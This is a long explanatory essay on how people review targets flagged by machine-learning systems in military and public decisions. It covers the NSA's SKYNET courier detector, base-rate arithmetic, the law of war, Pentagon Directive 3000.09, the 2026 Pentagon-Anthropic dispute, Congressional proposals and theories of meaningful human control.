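# Human judgement of machine-discovered patterns in military targeting and public decisions

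## What a machine-discovered pattern leaves for people to judge

A machine-discovered pattern is a regularity that a learning system finds in data and no person specified beforehand. Armies, welfare offices, child protection services and lenders use such patterns to pick out people, places or cases from populations too large to search by hand. The software flags a phone, household or loan application that fits the pattern, and somebody then has to decide what to do about it.

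The reviewer is the person who examines a flag before anyone acts on it, a larger job than the word suggests. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told Hendrix (2021), in *AI and National Security*, that people collect and format the data and must then assess the significance and validity of what comes out.

### From examples to a flag

Suppose an army is fighting an armed group whose leaders distrust telephones and send messages by courier. (The case is invented, but it closely resembles a real programme.) The army's analysts have the phone records of ten men they know to be couriers, and they want to find the others.

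They start by turning each phone's records into numbers called features: trips between cities per month, nights away from home, the share of calls that are incoming, and how often the SIM card changes. They do the same for a large random sample of phones and assume their owners are not couriers. Training software then searches for the combination of features that best separates the ten phones from the sample. The resulting rule is the machine-discovered pattern. People chose the features, but nobody wrote the rule, which may combine frequent trips, short stays and few outgoing calls in a way no analyst would have thought to look for.

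Next the software uses the pattern to score every phone in the country for its resemblance to the ten. Unless someone has checked the scores against known outcomes, they only rank the phones, so a score of 0.9 need not mean a 90 per cent chance that the owner is a courier. A person then sets a threshold, and the system flags any phone that scores above it. One phone that goes back and forth between two cities twice a month scores above the threshold, and its number appears on an analyst's screen.

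The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, ran the real programme. Its *SKYNET* (2012) is a set of slides, later leaked by Edward Snowden, in which analysts describe a search for al-Qaeda couriers among about 55 million phones in Pakistan. They had 80 features and the phones of seven known couriers. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* explains that they trained the software on six of the seven, then tested whether it could find the seventh among the records of 100,000 random phone users.

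The analysts' first detector averaged the known couriers and measured how far each phone lay from that average. At a setting that missed half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged about 20 per cent of everyone else. A random forest, which combines the results of many small decision trees, cut the false alarm rate to 0.18 per cent at the same miss rate. The analysts then added phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", keeping those with "interesting" travel patterns, and the false alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent. But a miss rate measured on seven phones is very rough, and the analysts had already filtered the extra examples by how they believed couriers travel.

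Even a perfectly measured error rate would show only how well software separates one set of phone records from another, not why a phone moves as it does. The analysts believed that the highest-scoring phone that travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, whom the slides label a member of al-Qaeda and an employee of Al Jazeera. The Intercept (2015) reported that Zaidan was the network's Islamabad bureau chief, had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and "absolutely" denied belonging to al-Qaeda. A reporter who covers armed groups travels to meet them and takes their calls, so his records can look like a courier's. The case is limited as evidence because Zaidan apparently had a watch-list number before the programme scored him, so the software probably did not create the suspicion. The slides also don't show anyone ordering a strike because of a score.

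### Relevance, significance and permissibility

In the example of the invented phone, the analyst knows that the phone resembles those of ten couriers. Whether to put its owner under surveillance, arrest him or kill him depends on three further judgements, none of which the score determines.

**Relevance** is whether the flagged pattern bears on the question being decided. Courier-like travel plainly bears on whose calls to look at next. It bears on whether the army may attack this man only through further claims: that he carries messages, that he carries them for the armed group, and that this work makes him a lawful target. A travelling cloth merchant may fit the pattern without carrying messages, and a reporter who brings home an interview tape is not carrying it for the armed group.

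Suchman gives a reason why better software may not fix this. In the textbook exercise, a system learns to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. Those categories are stable, so people can label thousands of examples without argument. But classifying someone as a "combatant" or "terrorist" depends on conduct, relationships and law, and people dispute the classifications. If an analyst's label in the training data was doubtful, it is still doubtful after the software has learned from it.

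**Significance** is how strongly the pattern supports the conclusion, given the error rates and the other evidence. Here the arithmetic tends to surprise people. The share of flags that are correct, called precision, depends on the base rate, which is the share of the whole population that truly belongs to the category sought:

precision = (base rate × share of couriers caught) ÷ (base rate × share of couriers caught + share of non-couriers × false alarm rate)

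Suppose the country has 20 million phones, 200 of which belong to couriers, and the army's detector catches half of the couriers. At the NSA's false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent, it would flag 100 couriers and about 36,000 other people, so roughly one flag in 361 would be right. At the better rate of 0.008 per cent, it would flag the same 100 couriers and about 1,600 other people, so about one flag in 17 would be right. Most of the people flagged would still not be couriers, even though the detector would clear more than 99.99 per cent of innocent phones, because there are so many innocent phones.

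Other evidence can raise the probability that the phone's owner is a courier. Suppose an informant names the owner, and this informant is ten times as likely to name a real courier as to name anyone else. The probability rises from 1 in 17 to about 38 per cent, which is still less likely than not. This holds only if the tip is independent of the phone records. If an officer showed the informant a list drawn from those records, the tip adds little evidence beyond the flag.

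The NSA analysts checked their results against the phones already under surveillance. Of the 500 top-scoring phones, 21 were among them, about 33 times as many as chance would give, and the analysts concluded that they were "on the right track". The overlap is real, but a phone under surveillance does not necessarily belong to a courier. In the visible part of the list, The Intercept found members of Pakistan's own intelligence service and one entry described only as "Sikh Extremist". The check measured how well the scores matched the agency's existing suspicions, which is weaker evidence than showing that the phones belonged to couriers.

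**Permissibility** is whether law and policy allow the proposed action. This depends on the action, so the same flag may justify one action but not another. An agency might lawfully keep the phone's records for another month on evidence far too weak to justify an arrest, let alone a missile strike. Similarly, a fraud flag in a civilian office may justify asking a family for its documents but not stopping its benefits.

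A correct answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. The army may establish beyond serious doubt that the phone's owner meets the group's commanders every month, but if he is a journalist, those meetings have almost no relevance to whether he is a fighter. The travel pattern may be relevant and the flag still weak, as in the one-in-17 case. The army may have excellent evidence that the man is a courier, and be right, but he may be asleep in a block of flats where an attack would kill thirty neighbours. A standing order that permits attacks on the group's military couriers also does not show that this man is one.

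### Who acts on the flag

In the invented case, the software raises a flag and does nothing more. It is a decision support system, which analyses data and recommends options while a person formally decides. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) lists uses of such systems, from filtering information and forecasting enemy movements to nominating targets. In one example, very close to the courier phone, a system can indicate a person as a potential target because his daily habits and movements, known as his pattern of life, correlate with those of people already under suspicion.

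An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and engages targets itself once someone has activated it. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy radar emitters as early as the 1990s, arguably qualifies, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). For Blanchard and Bruun, the practical difference is how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a fighter attacks unless something stops it, while the same error in a decision support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. So the safety of decision support depends on whether its users can challenge, correct or disregard its output.

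The usual vocabulary for the person's place is that of the loop:

- With a **human in the loop**, the system cannot act until a person approves.
- With a **human on the loop**, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.
- With a **human out of the loop**, the system acts without anyone's approval or supervision.

Just Security matches the first two roughly to the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The same weapon can also be used with different degrees of human control. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which it fires by itself. Anduril, a US defence company, marketed its Altius drone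 as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive described operators making the final decision on every engagement.

In the case of the courier phone, this vocabulary identifies where a person gives approval but not what that approval involves. An analyst who clicks "approve" is in the loop whether she spent a day on the man's history or only confirmed that the number on the screen matched the number on the list. The software has also chosen which phones she looks at. Nadibaidze, in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making*, warns that the presence of a human does not guarantee judgement that fits the context. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Blanchard and Bruun fear that this bias can reduce the person to a passive approver of recommendations.

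Regulation has focused more on weapons than on the software that identifies possible targets. The American policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also exempts systems that are not weapon systems. On a plain reading, that excludes software that gives an analyst a list of phones, even if the decision to strike starts with that list. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes to close that gap by treating the targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

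### The rules that govern an attack

Whatever the software's category, the law of war applies to the people who use it. A paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2020) stresses that the rules on attacks bind every party to a conflict, whether states fight each other or a state fights an armed group. Four of these rules matter for machine flags.

Under the principle of distinction, as the ICRC summarises it, attackers may aim only at combatants, fighters, military objectives and civilians who are directly participating in the hostilities. Civilians lose their protection only while they take "a direct part in hostilities", and the ICRC has published a volume of guidance on that phrase. A courier who carries attack orders to a unit in the field is in a different position under this rule from one who carries family letters or one who gave up the work last year, but nobody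 can tell them apart from travel records alone.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The ICRC calls this prohibition absolute, meaning that an attacker cannot argue that compliance was not feasible. The rule also depends on the pattern's significance, because if the machine has wrongly flagged a man as a target, killing him brings no military advantage and he counts among the civilian dead.

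The duty to take feasible precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it becomes apparent that they were mistaken. When a machine flags a target, the reviewer's main job is verification. Suchman's warning about the word "precision" applies here, because a missile may hit exactly the point someone chose, but its accuracy is no evidence that they chose the right person.

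The last issue is the presumption of civilian status in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which treats a person as a civilian when their status is in doubt. An earlier version of the US military's Law of War Manual, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, warned that such a presumption could encourage defenders to mix fighters with civilians. Since 2023 the manual has told commanders to presume that people are protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise. The Department of Defense added that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments.

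A flag is itself information available at the time, so that wording could allow a flag alone to "indicate" that a man is a military objective. The presumption would then end as soon as the software produced its output, and a one-in-17 chance could be treated as sufficient. For the presumption to have any effect, someone has to know how often such flags are wrong and look for evidence that does not come from the same records.

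Anyone who designs such a review, or judges whether one is real, therefore needs to know who decides that courier-like travel is relevant to the question, who weighs how much it proves about this man, and who determines that the proposed action is allowed. An assurance that a person approves each strike does not provide this information. Three people in separate offices may answer these questions, or one analyst may have a minute to answer them all, and one question may have nobody assigned to it. Whoever designs or judges the review also needs to know what information each person answering could see and how often they are right.

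## Reading a policy that promises a human in the loop

Legislators, auditors and reporters who want to know how an army reviews what its software flags can rarely watch an analyst do it. Instead, they have to work out what the reviewer does from a few sentences in a policy document. Some documents make this very hard because they describe the machine in detail but say little about the people.

### The people missing from the promise

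In March 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the former Google executive Eric Schmidt, published its final report. The commission described the promise of AI as a machine's ability to "perceive, decide, and act more quickly" and "with more accuracy" than a human, in a more complex environment. It also warned that AI would "compress decision time frames from minutes to seconds".

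In a guest post for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation she advises, Suchman replied that the commissioners lacked evidence for this promise. She also rejected their inference from it that the United States must pursue autonomous weapons because war is becoming too fast for human thought. Automation is a large part of why war is getting faster, and Suchman told Hendrix that governments could agree to slow down.

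Suchman's most useful point for anyone reading a policy is that people do much of the work that the commission's sentence attributes to the machine. The machine is the subject of every verb in that sentence. In the case of the courier phone, "perceive" would have to include the work of the analysts who chose the features, picked out ten known couriers and assumed that nobody in the random sample was a courier. "Decide" would have to include the work of the officer who set the threshold and whoever concluded that the phone's owner was a lawful target. "Both the input and the output are thoroughly human based," Suchman told Hendrix, from formatting the data to assessing the results.

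Suchman illustrated this with an example from the Pentagon. When a reporter asked Jack Shanahan, the first head of its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, what AI was, he cited Netflix and Amazon recommendations. Suchman pointed out that those systems work under unusually favourable conditions. The company has a constant supply of fresh data in its own format, it can see how well its predictions work, and a bad film recommendation harms nobody. An army, by contrast, may never learn whether a person it killed as a suspected courier was in fact a courier.

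The word "accuracy" in the commission's promise could mean hitting the chosen target or choosing the right one, two meanings that Suchman found were also confused in "precision". Suppose a missile hits the chosen phone 99 times in 100, and an army attacks every phone on a list where only one in 17 belongs to a courier. Of 100 missiles, about 6 would kill a courier and 93 would hit the chosen phone but kill someone else. A promise of "greater accuracy" that doesn't specify which kind could be true of this campaign.

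It is hard to establish how often real campaigns go wrong in this way. Suchman told Hendrix that known terrorists made up about 2 per cent of the people killed in remote counter-terrorism operations. She gave no source, and the unidentified dead may include fighters, so the figure can't be used as an error rate. *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”*, her later essay in Issues in Science and Technology, cites an investigation of predictive policing by the news outlet The Markup, in which fewer than 1 per cent of the predictions matched reported crimes. Outsiders cannot run the same check on military targeting, because the US and allied militaries do not publish the necessary details.

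Suchman's reply is much stronger for disputed categories such as "combatant" than for objects such as tanks. A machine may well find a tank in a photograph faster and more reliably than a tired analyst, and machines have improved greatly since 2021. She also shows only that people do the judging, and they may do it badly. An army could acknowledge its reviewers throughout a policy and still give them only ten seconds to check each phone number on a list.

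### Five questions to ask of a policy

A reader can test a policy by asking the same five questions of each sentence that mentions human judgement, control, oversight or responsibility:

- Who judges? The answer should be a role that some person holds, such as the targeting officer of a brigade.
- What do they judge? It could be whether the pattern is relevant, how much it proves, whether the attack is lawful, or only whether the equipment is working.
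- At which stage do they judge it? People make choices when they label the training data, set the threshold, put a name on a list and release the weapon.
- With what information? A reviewer who sees only the score can't assess the score.
- Who checks? Somebody other than the reviewer has to find out how often the reviewer was right, and has to have the power to act on the answer.

Reading such a policy is mostly clerical work. The reader finds the verb in the promise and writes down who performs it. If the verb is passive, or has been replaced with a noun such as "validation", the reader can try to identify the person from elsewhere in the document. The invented but typical sentence "All targets are validated prior to engagement" places validation before the attack but doesn't specify who does it or what it involves. The validator might be a lawyer with a file or a second program that checks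 whether the coordinates are in the right country.

Many of the blanks come from three omissions. A policy often mentions only the last approval and leaves out the people who chose the labels and the threshold. It may use passive verbs, so that nobody is assigned the duty. Or it may cover only autonomous weapons, which excludes software that recommends targets to a person.

A blank doesn't prove that nobody does the work, because a training manual, the rules of engagement or a classified order may assign it. The reader can ask whether one of them does.

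### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American text is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The department reissued it in January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". President Trump ordered another update in June 2026, due in early September, so the department may have replaced the 2023 wording.

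The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that weapons be "designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". Commanders and operators are the ones who judge, but this duty falls on the designers, who must make judgement possible. Commanders and operators must also act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, and the department's ethical principles require its personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these clauses specifies what is appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the reissue a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguities of the 2012 version, and the Arms Control Association noted that the drafters had again left the phrase about human judgment unexplained.

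A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous, and one that attacks targets "selected by an operator" is semi-autonomous, so what the operator judges depends on the meaning of "target selection". The drafters define it as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement", without specifying who or what does the identifying. In the invented courier case, software reduces 20 million phones to about 1,700 and an analyst approves one of them. One could argue that the analyst identified the target, or that the software did and she agreed.

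The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon favours the first reading. Such a weapon may handle "cuing potential targets to operators" and "prioritizing selected targets", provided that "operator control is retained over the decision" to select them. This proviso requires only that control be retained, and only over the final choice. An operator who can refuse a target has kept control in one sense, even if her screen would never show her a reason to refuse.

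When she chooses can matter just as much. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could then continue without a radio signal and use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets. Just Security describes a harder, hypothetical case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm then searches for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether the commander's earlier judgement still covers the targets it hits.

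The directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, with "transparent feedback on system status". Operators need this feedback, but it only describes the machine's state. An operator could know exactly which mode the system was in without knowing how often its flags are wrong. Another clause is more promising because it calls for data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The directive does not specify whether those personnel include the analyst reviewing the courier phone. If they do, she could ask where the ten examples came from.

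The directive is most specific about who reviews the weapons. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them, although the deputy secretary can waive these approvals "in cases of urgent military need". Before fielding, the officials verify, among other things, that tests have shown that the training and controls allow human judgement. So they examine the weapon and how its users are trained, but not a sample of the decisions those users later make.

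Even this review is hard for outsiders to observe. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked over several months whether any autonomous systems had passed it, officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons. The directive also binds only the Department of Defense. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations abroad.

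The glossary contains a subtler gap. Much of the directive is meant to prevent an "unintended engagement", which the glossary defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". Suppose the analyst approves the cloth merchant's phone as a target and the missile kills the merchant. She intended to hit the owner of that phone, so on a literal reading the engagement was intended. One could reply that she meant to kill a courier, and that the directive lists human error among the causes of failure. But a unit that counted only strikes on the wrong phone could report no unintended engagements for a year, even if it had repeatedly killed merchants it mistook for couriers.

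Most software that recommends targets is not subject to the strictest review. Software that is separate from any weapon appears to fall under the exemption for non-weapons. If the department treats the software as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, the general duties on design and testing apply but the senior review does not. This matters because in March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense made the Maven Smart System, which CSIS describes as software built for intelligence and targeting, a formal programme of record.

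The CSIS proposal to treat targeting software as a weapon system would not fully close this gap. Its definition covers only software that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", which excludes a program that ranks phones but needs a person to click before it proceeds.

### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 the Pentagon set an "AI-first" agenda, to be pursued at "wartime speed". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes the three memoranda of 9 January and the speech by Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth three days later that set it out. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that on 9 January Hegseth also ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept that the military may deploy their models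 for "any lawful use".

That phrase doesn't identify the user or who must decide whether a use is lawful, though it does establish that the supplier doesn't decide. For an attack, the decision depends on facts about the target that somebody has to verify.

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using the company's technology. Hegseth then directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

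There is a serious argument for the government's position. Voters can remove a president and a court martial can try an officer, but neither has much power over a company that withdraws a model during an operation. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed in June, therefore directs agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to legal limits and temporary waivers.

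The argument for Anthropic's position starts from the claim that the law and existing policy rule out little. Horowitz said in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". If so, "any lawful use" could include fully autonomous weapons as soon as officials approved one, and a supplier's contract was one of the few fixed limits. But such a limit binds only that supplier, and the government can buy from another.

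Both sides were arguing about who may set the outer limits. The courier phone falls within those limits on either view, because a model that ranked foreign phones for an analyst would be neither a fully autonomous weapon nor domestic surveillance. The safeguards that Liang describes would not have applied to it. Even if Anthropic had got everything it wanted, the analyst might still have had ten seconds per phone.

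The June memorandum adds little about her. It mentions human oversight once, in a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for it. Commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for ensuring that their people meet "these obligations", but the obligations in the preceding sentences concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the civil liberties and privacy of Americans. Those sentences don't mention the owner of a phone in Pakistan, although a separate clause requires AI systems to operate within applicable law. The memorandum also defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", but doesn't specify who has this ability. Corrective action after a missile strike comes too late for the person it killed. The memorandum provides for a classified annex, which may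 fill some of these gaps.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, challenged the Pentagon about the rewrite within days, in a letter that DefenseScoop (2026) obtained. Gallego (2026) asked what safeguards would protect civilians in host countries from both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. His office warned in a statement against any revision that would shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. The warning assumes that the current text secures that judgement. The text does secure the opportunity to exercise it, but it is much less clear whether it ensures that commanders and operators do so.

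### The proposals in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the Pentagon's phrase more concrete in its draft of the annual defence bill, completed on 10 June 2026. The draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The department would therefore have to make sure that people exercise judgement, as well as build weapons that allow it. The committee also wanted commanders and operators to have "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

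The draft then requires that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it, and to take manual control if it fails. The people controlling it must receive adequate monitoring data. The system must also keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and the department would maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The records would be the most valuable item for someone auditing the courier programme, who could use them to reconstruct why the software ranked one phone above another. But in Liang's account, the required records cover how the system selected the target, with no mention of what the analyst saw, how long she looked or why she agreed. An auditor might therefore be able to explain why the software flagged a phone but not why the analyst approved it.

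Under the draft, the Pentagon's office for operational testing would make sure that systems work as expected in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's own budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Readers of a policy should find out how many people the office responsible for checking employs, as well as which office it is.

The draft would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it omits the ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in her own bill. It therefore guarantees human control only over the final decision, and a president could personally order a launch against a list of cities and bases that software had drawn up.

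The House committee's version has fewer specifics and defers more to the Pentagon. In the summer of 2026, Liang considered it uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate text. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcomed the senators' efforts but found important gaps in the protection of civilians.

On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists decision support systems alongside autonomous targeting tools, so the organisers avoided the usual restriction to weapons. The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts. They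 told the commission that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This is testimony from critics, not a measurement of how reviewers perform. But if the witnesses are right, a law that requires only an approval would not solve the problem.

### Britain, the United Nations and the Trump–Xi talks

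Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, an article for the charity Action on Armed Violence, raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties in Britain's plans for autonomous targeting. He also criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. If he is right, the ministry could have a well-worded policy on human control and still be unable to tell how often its reviewers approve the wrong target.

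In 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, agreed to convene experts on autonomous weapons, and a formal group of government experts followed in 2016. The UN's New Agenda for Peace of 2023 set 2026 as the date for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. Negotiators were still discussing draft text, including the definitions, in 2025. In July 2026 Just Security reported that the core goals remained unmet, partly because states disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. A ban would not necessarily help the analyst with the courier phone, because a ban limited to weapons that operate without a person would permit a system in which a person approves every flag without reading it.

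The understanding between the United States and China is harder to assess because its wording is reported second-hand. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. According to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

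"Involved" requires very little, since even a clerk who forwards a target list is involved in the decision. "Under human control" leaves out what the human must do. Two rival powers may still gain something from publicly endorsing the principle, because each can now complain if the other openly abandons it. But neither could show that the other had broken it by approving flags too quickly.

### The case for flexible wording

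American officials have deliberately left "appropriate" undefined. In a 2016 statement to the United Nations, which Just Security cites, US diplomats said the right level of human judgement depends on factors including the weapon's operating environment, its function, the time available and how the weapon might fail.

They have a point, because a ship's crew facing thirty incoming missiles cannot study each one. The crew makes its judgements beforehand, by deciding what the defensive system may shoot at, where and for how long. The directive therefore exempts some supervised systems from senior review if they fire only at objects and defend crewed vehicles or bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The analyst with the courier phone may have days, and her target is a man. A rule that required the same deliberation in both cases would either leave the crew too little time to defend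 the ship or rush the analyst's decision.

Fixed quantities can also backfire. If an army required at least two minutes of review per flag, a busy unit might treat two minutes as the standard and plan its staffing around it.

These are good reasons not to write a single level of judgement into a policy for every weapon. But if the right level depends on the setting, somebody who knows the setting has to choose it for each system before it goes into use, and write it down so that others can object. The directive's senior review comes close to this for autonomous weapons, because named officials must consider how commanders will use the system. Semi-autonomous weapons and separate targeting software don't go through this review, so the "appropriate" level for them may be whatever the unit happens to use.

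The department has also shown that it can write a flexible rule that still sets a limit. It lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class of targets, such as one model of tank. Just Security's case of the scattered tanks shows that the boundary is still unclear. But an officer who sent drones to destroy every tank of a certain model would clearly be wrong to call them semi-autonomous.

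Readers can therefore test any flexible phrase by trying to describe conduct that would break it. An analyst who approves 200 phones in an hour without knowing the false alarm rate has exercised some judgement, and nobody could show from the wording alone that the level was inappropriate. But if a law requires records of target selection and a unit has none, the unit has broken the law.

A policy for the courier detector could pass the test and still allow for differing circumstances. It might read: "Before the system is used, the commander sets in writing the number of flags an analyst may review in a day. For each flag, the analyst examines the phone records, the share of earlier flags that proved wrong and any evidence from other sources, and records why the owner is or is not a lawful target. An officer from outside the unit re-examines a sample every month and can suspend the system."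 The captain of the ship would write a different policy, with limits on area and duration instead of a daily number of flags. She would still have to sign it, and somebody else would have to examine what the system shot at.

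## Setting the standard that human review must meet

### The origin of "meaningful human control"

The Pentagon asks for "appropriate" human judgement. For more than a decade, campaigners, philosophers and NATO researchers have tried to work out what a rival phrase, "meaningful human control", requires a person to know and be able to do.

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a reply to a British promise. In March 2013 Lord Astor, a junior defence minister, told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting a drone fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. In *Killer Robots* (2013), the campaign group Article 36 pointed out the conflict and called on the government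 to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The group argued that "human control" by itself rules out almost nothing, because somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission.

The group listed three requirements. The people who plan an attack must have information, including why a person or system suggested a specific object as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. An analyst who sees only the courier phone's score lacks the required information, because she can't tell why the software suggested that phone.

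That November the group sent diplomats in Geneva a memo, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013). It gave an example of empty control, in which a person presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. That person is in the loop by any definition. The memo also described how weapons find their targets through proxies, measurable features that stand in for something that cannot be measured directly. Some artillery shells search an area for the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine, which a tractor or a school bus may match. Travelling like a courier is also a proxy, because no sensor can detect that a man is carrying orders.

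As the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" spread, people dropped the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists the resulting readings as control over weapon systems, over their critical functions, or over individual attacks. The choice matters in the courier phone case because a commander who can switch the detector off at any time controls the system, but may have no idea whether the next man on the list is a courier.

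Here, "meaningful human control" means control good enough that the outcome follows human reasons and a person can fairly be held responsible for it. A review is nominal if the reviewer approves something she is unable to assess.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, developed a theory of meaningful human control. They based it on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) summarises that account as holding that a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man who hits someone during a seizure isn't responsible, because his arm would have moved whatever reasons he had to keep it still.

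The Delft philosophers turned this into two conditions for systems of people and machines. The first, tracking, requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The second, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

One can test the tracking condition on a flagged target by changing a fact that ought to change the decision and asking whether the decision would change. Suppose the phone's owner sells cloth and has never carried a message. That is a decisive reason not to attack him, but the detector can't respond to it, since his travel looks the same as a courier's. The arrangement tracks this reason only if someone later in the process would find out that he sells cloth and stop the attack. The same goes for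 a courier who gave up the work last year. If the missile would be launched in every case, the arrangement fails the condition no matter how many people approved. An arrangement in which an analyst rejects every tenth phone to look careful also fails, because her refusals don't depend on reasons for or against attacking.

Failures of tracing are harder to notice. Suppose the engineer who built the detector knows its false alarm rate but thinks he is supplying leads for further surveillance. The analyst knows that she will answer for the strikes she approves, but nobody has told her the false alarm rate. Together they know everything the tracing condition requires, but the condition is not met because one person must know all of it.

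An arrangement can also meet the tracing condition and fail the other. A commander might understand the detector perfectly, accept full responsibility and order a strike on every phone above the threshold, which would still kill the merchant.

Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks tracking is the wrong requirement. He imagines a smart thermostat that keeps his office at the temperature he finds comfortable. On the day a colleague with a medical condition visits, Wood is wearing a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room and the colleague suffers. The device didn't respond to the moral reason for keeping the room warm. Wood says he still had control of it but failed in his duty.

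He is right that control and good conduct are different, since an officer who deliberately shells a village is in control of the guns. One reply is that the "system" in the tracking condition includes the man as well as the thermostat, and that he could have responded to the reason even though the device could not. Someone inspecting a review of flags still has to find out whether anything about the merchant could have saved him, regardless of whether his death was a failure of control or a wrong committed by people who had control.

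### Extending the standard to software that only advises

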